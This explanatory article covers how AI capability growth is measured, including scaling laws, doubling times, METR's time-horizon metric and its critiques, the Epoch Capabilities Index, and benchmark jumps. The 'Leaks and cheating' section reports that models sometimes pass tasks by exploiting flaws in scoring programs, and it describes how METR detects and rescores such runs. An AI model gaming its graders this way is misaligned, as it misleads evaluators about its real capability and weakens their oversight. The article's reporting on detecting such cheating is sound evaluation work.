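# How fast AI capabilities can grow over months and years, and what limits sustained growth

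## What a rate of capability gain is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write programs, prove theorems and run data analyses that they could not a few years ago, and researchers try to measure how quickly these abilities grow. A capability gain is the change in what AI systems can do, on a stated measure, over a stated period. The pace of progress is the gain per unit of time, and acceleration is a rise in that pace compared with an earlier period.

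Well-informed people disagree about the pace. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, judged that the models of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The same month, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research work are much shorter than the best-known benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) imply. Evaluating such claims requires some understanding of how developers build the models and how growth rates work.

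### How developers make a language model

Most of these systems are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text. At each point, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the developer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. The loss is the average penalty for giving the real token a low probability, so a lower loss means better predictions.

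The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a maths problem or fixing a bug in a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. This suits verifiable tasks, whose success a computer can check quickly. Mathematics and programming have many such tasks, and *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that developers have explicitly targeted both fields.

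Developers can also improve performance after training ends by using more inference compute, which is the computation a model uses when it runs. For example, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make ten attempts and keep the best. The "reasoning models" that appeared in 2024 combine heavier reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning. A model's level of capability therefore depends on how much time and computation it is given.

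### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates the loss to the resources that went into training. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the first large set of these laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), for three resources: parameters, training tokens and computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

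Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the resource, for instance compute. $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that no amount of the resource removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants that researchers fit to training runs. The exponent $\alpha$ is usually small, so large multiples of compute reduce the loss only modestly. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, and halving that part takes about a million times the compute ($2^{20}$). A developer who wants the same proportional improvement every year has to multiply the resource by a constant factor each year rather than add a fixed amount.

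Parameters and data also have to stay in balance. A network with too few parameters cannot make use of more text, and extra parameters stay undertrained if there is too little text. According to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to split a fixed compute budget is to grow the two roughly in proportion. They tested this rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat much larger models trained with the same compute on fewer tokens.

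Researchers typically fit these laws while holding the architecture and the training data fixed, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that both the form of the curve and its coefficients may change with the type of network and the range of sizes. The laws also predict only loss, not which tasks a model with a given loss will be able to do.

### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

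Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation, which *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) restates, is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Chinchilla outperformed rival models trained with the same compute because its developers used a better training method. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which means that better methods achieve the same performance with less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain precisely. If training with the old method takes compute $C$, and the new method matches the result with $C/f$, then $f$ is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, a method that needs a quarter of the compute has $f = 4$.

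Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that in one year a developer triples its training compute, from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and also finds methods that need only a quarter as much compute for the same result. Its effective compute has grown 3 × 4 = 12-fold. With the old methods, it would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train an equally capable model.

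$f$ can depend on scale, which complicates the multiplication. A method might save half the compute in a small run and nine-tenths in a huge one. A developer would then see its measured efficiency rise just from building bigger models, even if nobody had discovered anything new.

### The shapes of growth

Growth is linear when a quantity gains the same amount in each period (1, 2, 3, 4) and exponential when it multiplies by the same factor (1, 2, 4, 8). Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. It adds more each year than the year before, but its pace in doublings per year stays the same, so larger yearly gains alone are not acceleration.

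In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings then takes less than 70 months in total, so the formula reaches infinity at 70 months. The hyperbola, one of the eight curves Epoch AI fits to AI progress, also reaches infinity on a definite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a process that follows such a curve must depart from it before that date.

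S-shaped growth starts out close to exponential and levels off as it nears a ceiling. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. The quantity still grows at 90% of its original rate when it is at a tenth of the ceiling, and at 50% when it is halfway there. The early part of the curve is hard to tell from an exponential, particularly with noisy data.

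A logarithmic scale makes these shapes easier to tell apart. Equal distances on it represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Linear growth appears as a curve that gradually flattens. Faster-than-exponential growth curves upward, and an S-curve is nearly straight at first, then levels off.

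Readers need to check a chart's vertical axis before interpreting its trend. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's main measure before fitting its curves, so a straight line in that analysis means the measure is growing exponentially, and an upward bend means it is growing faster than exponentially.

### The arithmetic of doubling times

For a quantity that doubles every $T$ months, the growth factor over a year is

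$$G = 2^{12/T}$$

and a factor over any other period follows by putting that number of months in place of the 12.

| Doubling time | Growth in a quarter | Growth in a year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19x | 2x | 8x |
| 7 months | 1.35x | 3.3x | 35x |
| 4 months | 1.68x | 8x | 510x |
| 3.6 months | 1.78x | 10x | 1,000x |
| 3.5 months | 1.81x | 10.8x | 1,250x |

Doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months are hard to tell apart over one quarter without good measurements, because they produce growth of 1.35x and 1.8x. Over three years, the growth factor for the shorter doubling time is about thirty times larger.

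Doubling the pace of growth halves the doubling time and squares the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every 7 months goes through 1.7 doublings a year and grows 3.3x. At twice the pace, it doubles every 3.5 months, or 3.4 times a year, and grows 10.8x.

Doubling the overall pace of progress through software alone requires software progress to more than double, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic assessment.) The developer whose effective compute grew 12-fold in a year got 3x from compute and 4x from methods. Doubling that pace squares the growth factor, to 144x a year. If training compute still only triples, methods have to supply the remaining 48x, so algorithmic efficiency must improve at about 2.8 times its former pace. Cotra's own estimate for Anthropic is roughly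 2.5 to 3 times.

### Why the measure comes first

"Twice as capable" has no meaning until someone names a measure. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that doubling in the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model whose time horizon has gone from one hour to two may be no better at translating a poem.

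Test scores have a similar problem. A model that moves from 45% to 90% on a benchmark has doubled its score and cut its errors by a factor of 5.5. The next one, at 99%, has raised the score by a tenth and cut the errors tenfold. The percentages can't show which step was bigger. Once the best models all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer separates them. Researchers then write a harder one, whose scores don't continue the old series, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

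Some researchers combine many benchmarks into one index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The zero point of such an index is arbitrary, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. Epoch AI scaled its mathematics index, for example, so that one chosen model scores 130 and another 150. Calling the second model 15% better is like calling 23 degrees Celsius 15% hotter than 20. Differences in points are meaningful, and so are ratios between slopes. An index that rises 20 points in a year after rising 10 the year before, for example, has doubled its pace. METR's finding about Anthropic is a ratio between slopes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. This does not mean that Claude became "twice as good", or that progress doubled on everything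 the index leaves out.

Different measures can give conflicting results. Epoch AI found a clear speed-up on three of its four measures but none on the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted.

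### Three expectations

Some people expect steady exponential growth, in which the inputs to AI (money, chips, researchers, better methods) each grow by a fairly constant factor and capability follows a straight line on a suitable scale. The usual precedent is Moore's law. The density of components on a chip kept doubling for more than 50 years, according to an Indian Express article on METR. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said her team had not expected "such a straight line" in its own data. A burst of quick progress need not mean the trend has changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* mentions two other explanations: a developer may be catching up with its rivals, or it may have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it cannot repeat and that brings later gains forward.

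Others expect acceleration because AI systems have begun to do AI research. Better models help researchers find better methods, which produce better models sooner, so the doubling time shrinks. In the extreme form of this process, recursive self-improvement, a system designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this possible but "not inevitable". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that in some economic models, automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

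The third group expects growth to slow as inputs run short. A budget that triples every year is 243 times as large after five years, and at some point investors, power grids or chip factories cannot supply the next tripling. Good training text is also finite. Each improvement in method takes more work than the last, so a constant research effort yields less and less. On this view, progress could continue for a long time, but the doubling time would lengthen, and the straight line on the logarithmic chart would turn out to be the early part of an S-curve.

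### Why weeks and months matter

Evaluators need time to test a model, and engineers need time to build safeguards and fix the problems found in testing. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks. In that time, a quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by 28%, and one that doubles every 3.5 months grows by 65%. Anthropic meanwhile finished training three new internal models between July and October 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that if each model also helps to build the next, every round leaves less time to check a model before it starts work on its successor. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks increase.

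With this timing in mind, Anthropic's chief executive has called for "speed limits" on self-improvement while rejecting a halt to AI development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on safeguards. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

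## Benchmark series put on a common scale

A single benchmark rarely stays useful for more than a few years. When MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics, came out in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, against 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small may be noise.

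Percentages also distort the trend. Even if models' underlying ability rose at a constant rate, their scores would stay low while most questions were out of reach, then climb quickly, then flatten near the ceiling. Separately, once a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they tend to end up in training data, and a model can then answer from memory.

Humanity's Last Exam, from early 2025, is a harder successor to MMLU. The best model at its release scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 the best score was 44.7%. But those scores don't show how much harder the new exam is than the old one. Measuring that requires a scale that covers both weak and strong models. METR bases its scale on how long tasks take people, while Epoch AI derives one statistically from the overlap between many benchmarks.

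### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Their tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of the 170 tasks in the original suite are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a METR collection of tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours. The easiest tasks are about as hard as a factual question about a programming language's syntax. According to Lee, one of the hardest is to repair the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

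*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it measures new models, describes how METR measures time horizons. METR hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs the model on every task six times inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Software scores each run.

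The last step is to fit a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. In terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,\log_2\frac{h_{50}}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $p$ is the model's predicted chance of success, and $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon. The right-hand side is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon, multiplied by the slope $\beta$. When $t = h_{50}$, the logarithm is zero, so $p = 0.5$. With a steep slope, the model goes from almost always succeeding to almost always failing over a narrow range of task lengths.

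### A worked example

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers determine the whole curve. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and $\ln 4 = 1.386$. The 27-minute point lies $\log_2(289/27) = 3.42$ doublings below the 289-minute point. So

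$$\beta = \frac{1.386}{3.42} = 0.405$$

and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.405}$, or about two-thirds. The same slope gives a horizon for any other success rate:

| Success rate | Odds | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3.4 | 27 min |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 5.4 | 6.7 min |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 7.3 | 1.9 min |
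| 99% | 99 to 1 | 11.3 | 7 seconds |

The bottom row is not credible because it assumes that the slope between half an hour and five hours continues unchanged for another eight doublings. To check that assumption, METR would need enough very short tasks to tell a 1% failure rate from 2%. With 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, a model that succeeds 99% of the time fails on fewer than one of them on average, and a single broken task would change the estimate. METR gives essentially this reason for not reporting a 99% horizon.

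In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that reliability has always been the technology's main weakness, and that nobody knows how the curves behave at 95% or 99%. METR responds that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher reliability. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but METR has not measured it. Results at the two thresholds can still differ for a single model. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Its curve was flatter, so most of the gain was on long tasks.

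A model can consistently succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI dispenses with human timing. It uses an item-response model, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Every AI model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$ and every benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$, and the expected score depends on the gap between them:

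$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The constant $\alpha_b$ controls how sharply scores on benchmark $b$ rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. Suppose model A scores 90% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, while model B scores 70% on the new one and hasn't been tested on the old one. With $\alpha = 1$ for both benchmarks, A is 2.2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 0.85 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is about 3 units harder. B is 0.85 above the new benchmark's difficulty, which places it 1.7 units above A. B's predicted score on the old benchmark is therefore 98%. A chain of such overlaps can place models with no benchmark in common on the same scale.

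The units are arbitrary because only the gap $C_m - D_b$ enters the formula. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the result, and neither does multiplying them all by ten if every $\alpha$ is divided by ten.

A less obvious problem is that the spacing between models may depend on the choice of curve. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same distance as a rise from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and rank the models in the same order, but put different distances between them. A statement such as "the index rose twice as fast this year" stays true if the zero or unit changes, but it might not if the curve changes.

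Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for an AI. METR's fit assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 current tasks. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In Lee's summary of METR's results, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which spans almost all of the flat part of the curve. Some of the rapid growth in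 that period may therefore be due to the frontier being on this flat part.

### What the series show

The seven-month doubling time comes from the 2025 paper, which covered models released since 2019. The paper also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that only six data points supported that.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53 others. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Estimates for older models mostly fell and those for recent ones rose, which makes the growth trend steeper. One version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 from 138 to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

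| Series | Models released | Doubling time (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 2019 onward | 196 days (162–223) |
| TH1.1, with old estimates for pre-2023 models | 2019 onward | 197 days |
| Original suite | 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) |
| TH1.1 | 2023 onward | 131 days (107–161) |
| Original suite | 2024 onward | 109 days |
| TH1.1 | 2024 onward | 89 days |

Over the full period, the two suites give almost the same doubling time. The starting year affects the result more than the choice of tasks does. On TH1.1, the doubling time falls from 6.5 months to under three as later starting years exclude the early models. Each later start also leaves fewer models to fit, and the last two rows have no intervals.

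Individual horizons are far less certain than these rates. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from under two hours to 21 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, calls the measurement "extremely noisy." When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

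METR's tracker is also incomplete. Evaluating a model takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has skipped several notable releases, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A trend line through the frontier therefore depends partly on which models METR had time to evaluate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gave the next estimate. Using TH2, a new set of longer tasks, it found a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). That is within TH1.1's interval for models since 2023, near its fast end, but slower than TH1.1's estimate of 89 days for models since 2024.

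### Checking one scale against the other

Among the models that METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, a rule of thumb that Naam reports. Epoch AI puts the recent rise in the best ECI score at about 15 points a year. Together these imply

$$\frac{15 \text{ points a year}}{5 \text{ points per doubling}} = 3 \text{ doublings a year}$$

or one every four months, between the 3.6 months of the November update and the 4.3 months of TH1.1 since 2023. The result is sensitive to the conversion rate. If a doubling took six points instead of five, the same rise would imply 4.8 months.

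The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers get the five-point rule by comparing ECI scores and horizons for the same models. Over the period those models cover, the ECI trend has to roughly reproduce the trend in horizons. The check does show that five points per doubling has been a fairly stable rate. It also shows that METR's fast recent trend isn't specific to its own tasks, since an index that draws on many other benchmarks has risen at a compatible rate. The four-month doubling time describes recent years only. By Naam's reading of METR's chart, the 80% horizon went from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is around 12 doublings in six years, or one every six months.

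The conversion becomes more useful, but also riskier, for models beyond METR's 16-hour limit. Benjamin Todd made a similar conversion from Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the earlier relationship between index scores and task length continues, and it was not based on results from tasks that long.

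### Too few long tasks

Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* points out that the range that mattered most in 2025, tasks of two to four hours, had only six samples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained its next model on such contests could raise the model's time horizon a good deal without making it better at anything else.

METR largely accepts that the suite was thin. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. The interval's upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

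This didn't help for long. A model that solves nearly every task leaves too few failures to pin down the upper end of the curve, so the interval widens again. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR revised that estimate in March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its regularization (a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves). The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

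The human data is weakest for the long tasks that separate the newest models. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. As a result, people had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1. For the others, METR used experts' guesses or times from its own quality checks.

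### Who the human testers were

Witkin's most serious criticism is of the timings that METR did collect. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff. The original time-horizon study used 286 of their successful attempts for its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Witkin considers this sample far too small and too biased to represent software engineers in general. He adds that paying the engineers by the hour gave them a reason to work slowly.

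The testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, but he also reports that they got a bonus for succeeding and a larger one for beating everyone else's time, which partly offsets his objection about pay. His complaint about the sample is fair, and METR doesn't claim that its testers are typical. It describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR says its times probably overestimate what an expert would need, because the testers came to each task without background knowledge. It recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

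The estimated pace of progress depends on whether the errors are proportionally the same for short and long tasks. If the testers were uniformly twice as slow as typical engineers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would shift up without changing slope.

METR treats each task's human time as an exact number. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead accounted for the uncertainty caused by few attempts, failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, because METR's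 average leaves out people who gave up and so understates how hard the tasks are.

Without more data from METR, ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. This would compress the upper end of the scale, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. If weaker testers tended to get the harder tasks, horizons would be growing more slowly than reported.

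### What human time leaves out

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to the scale itself, arguing that the time a task takes people depends on too many things to track how hard it is for an AI. METR's chart put GPT-4 at about 4 minutes. They write that one could probably assemble one reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and another that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half of each right. Fithian's flat stretch gives them some support, at least between 2 and 30 minutes. But over a wider range, human time does predict AI failure, since METR's fit would not work otherwise.

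The level of the time horizon doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. METR agrees, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. It argues only that the growth rate carries over, because its follow-up work in other domains found similar exponential trends from different starting points.

Witkin also points out that the tasks are tidy. A program can score all of them, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and none involves working with other people or AI agents. METR rated its tasks for messiness, and in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks the chart showing this should have been the headline result. That would have made the reported level of capability considerably lower, but its effect on the reported pace of progress is less clear. The paper's later version, *Measuring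 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found little evidence that progress is slower on somewhat more realistic tasks, but did not rule out a slower trend on software engineers' actual work.

### Leaks and cheating

METR keeps most of its tasks private, but according to Witkin, about 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the time-horizon study and found that eleven had public solutions and ten more had public task descriptions. Models may have memorised some of this material, but it is hard to say how much this affects the trend. Newer models have had more chances to see the solutions, which would exaggerate growth. However, their scores depend most on the longest tasks, and Witkin does not show that the public solutions are concentrated among those tasks.

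Cheating during the test is harder to deal with. A model can sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide whether to rescore them. TH1.1 also removed or modified some tasks because they were easy to cheat on.

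Those decisions can change a horizon substantially. With the slope from the Opus 4.5 example, a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks at some length has a 50% horizon twice that length. If reviewers decide that a sixth of those successes were cheating and count them as failures, the success rate drops to 50% and the horizon halves. At a doubling time of four months, halving the horizon removes four months of apparent progress. Counting the same runs as valid, or excluding them, would give different horizons. METR had a scoring problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and said its time-horizon figures for that model were not robust.

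## The record of jumps and the choice of curve

Public data directly show how much the best models gain in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI publishes ECI scores with release dates, and its 1 September 2026 edition covers models since early 2023. The frontier on a given date is the highest score among models released by then, and the gain over a period is the frontier at the end minus the frontier at the start. The last row of the table uses the score of 166 that Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out just after the September edition.

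| End of | Best model so far | ECI | Gain in 3 months | Gain in 6 months | Gain in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 17.5 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 13.4 |
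| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 13.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 3.9 | 7.4 | 15.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | about 4 | about 7 | 16 |

Quarterly gains vary by more than a factor of three, from 2.0 to 6.6 points. Yearly gains since the end of 2024 vary much less, from 12.4 to 18.1. At roughly five points per doubling of the 80% time horizon, the horizon grows 1.3x to 2.5x in a quarter and about 6x to 12x in a year. Yearly gains have risen steadily since December 2025, but the largest was in the year that ended in March 2025.

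Some of the quarterly variation depends on when models happen to be released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025. If it had waited a day, the gain for the first quarter of 2025 would have been zero and the gain for the second 4.8 points instead of 2.9. Releases have become frequent, which makes the steps smaller. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

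Scores also change between editions. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's edition with data to December 2025 and 153.3 in the September 2026 edition, a change equal to about a month of progress at the recent rate. Claude Fable 5 was slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro in the edition with models up to June 2026, and so set no record, but it is slightly above in the September edition. Its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about as wide as the largest quarterly gain in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the institute moved the index on 4 November to a new statistical model that allows direct comparisons between models. By then Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about to appear at the top, but subtracting an old score from a new one would mix the change in method with the change in capability.

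### Why test scores leap

Scores on single benchmarks have risen far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model when the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

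The ECI rose by less than 8 points between late March and September. The two records are compatible because, in Epoch AI's fits of score against index, scores climb fastest in the middle of a benchmark's range. For example, Epoch AI lists two OpenAI models from the same day, GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 and GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142.0. They scored 8% and 19% respectively on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

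The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a rough check. Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155.0 and Astra 166. On a logistic curve through their scores, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 1.7 with each point of ECI, and the success rate goes from 10% to 90% in about eight points, or seven months at the recent rate. For Opus 5, which has an ECI of 161.6, the curve predicts 14%, but the model scored 30%. So a smooth rise in general capability explains most of the leap, and something more specific, perhaps training on similar games, may explain the rest. Three models are too few to test this further.

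Scores also depend on the testing conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation obtained this score and the 62.7% on the same day, but the 99.9% came from a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard scaffold, so only that score is comparable with the March one.

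Scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 98% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's figure for Astra. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the first score was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers. When the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong, so correcting errors raises the scores of good models even if the models haven't changed. The rise from two or three problems out of 50 to 42 out of 43 is still very large, whatever the corrections contributed.

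Researchers had an earlier version of this argument about "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero up to a certain model size, then rose sharply. This suggested that a slightly larger model might have an ability nobody had predicted.

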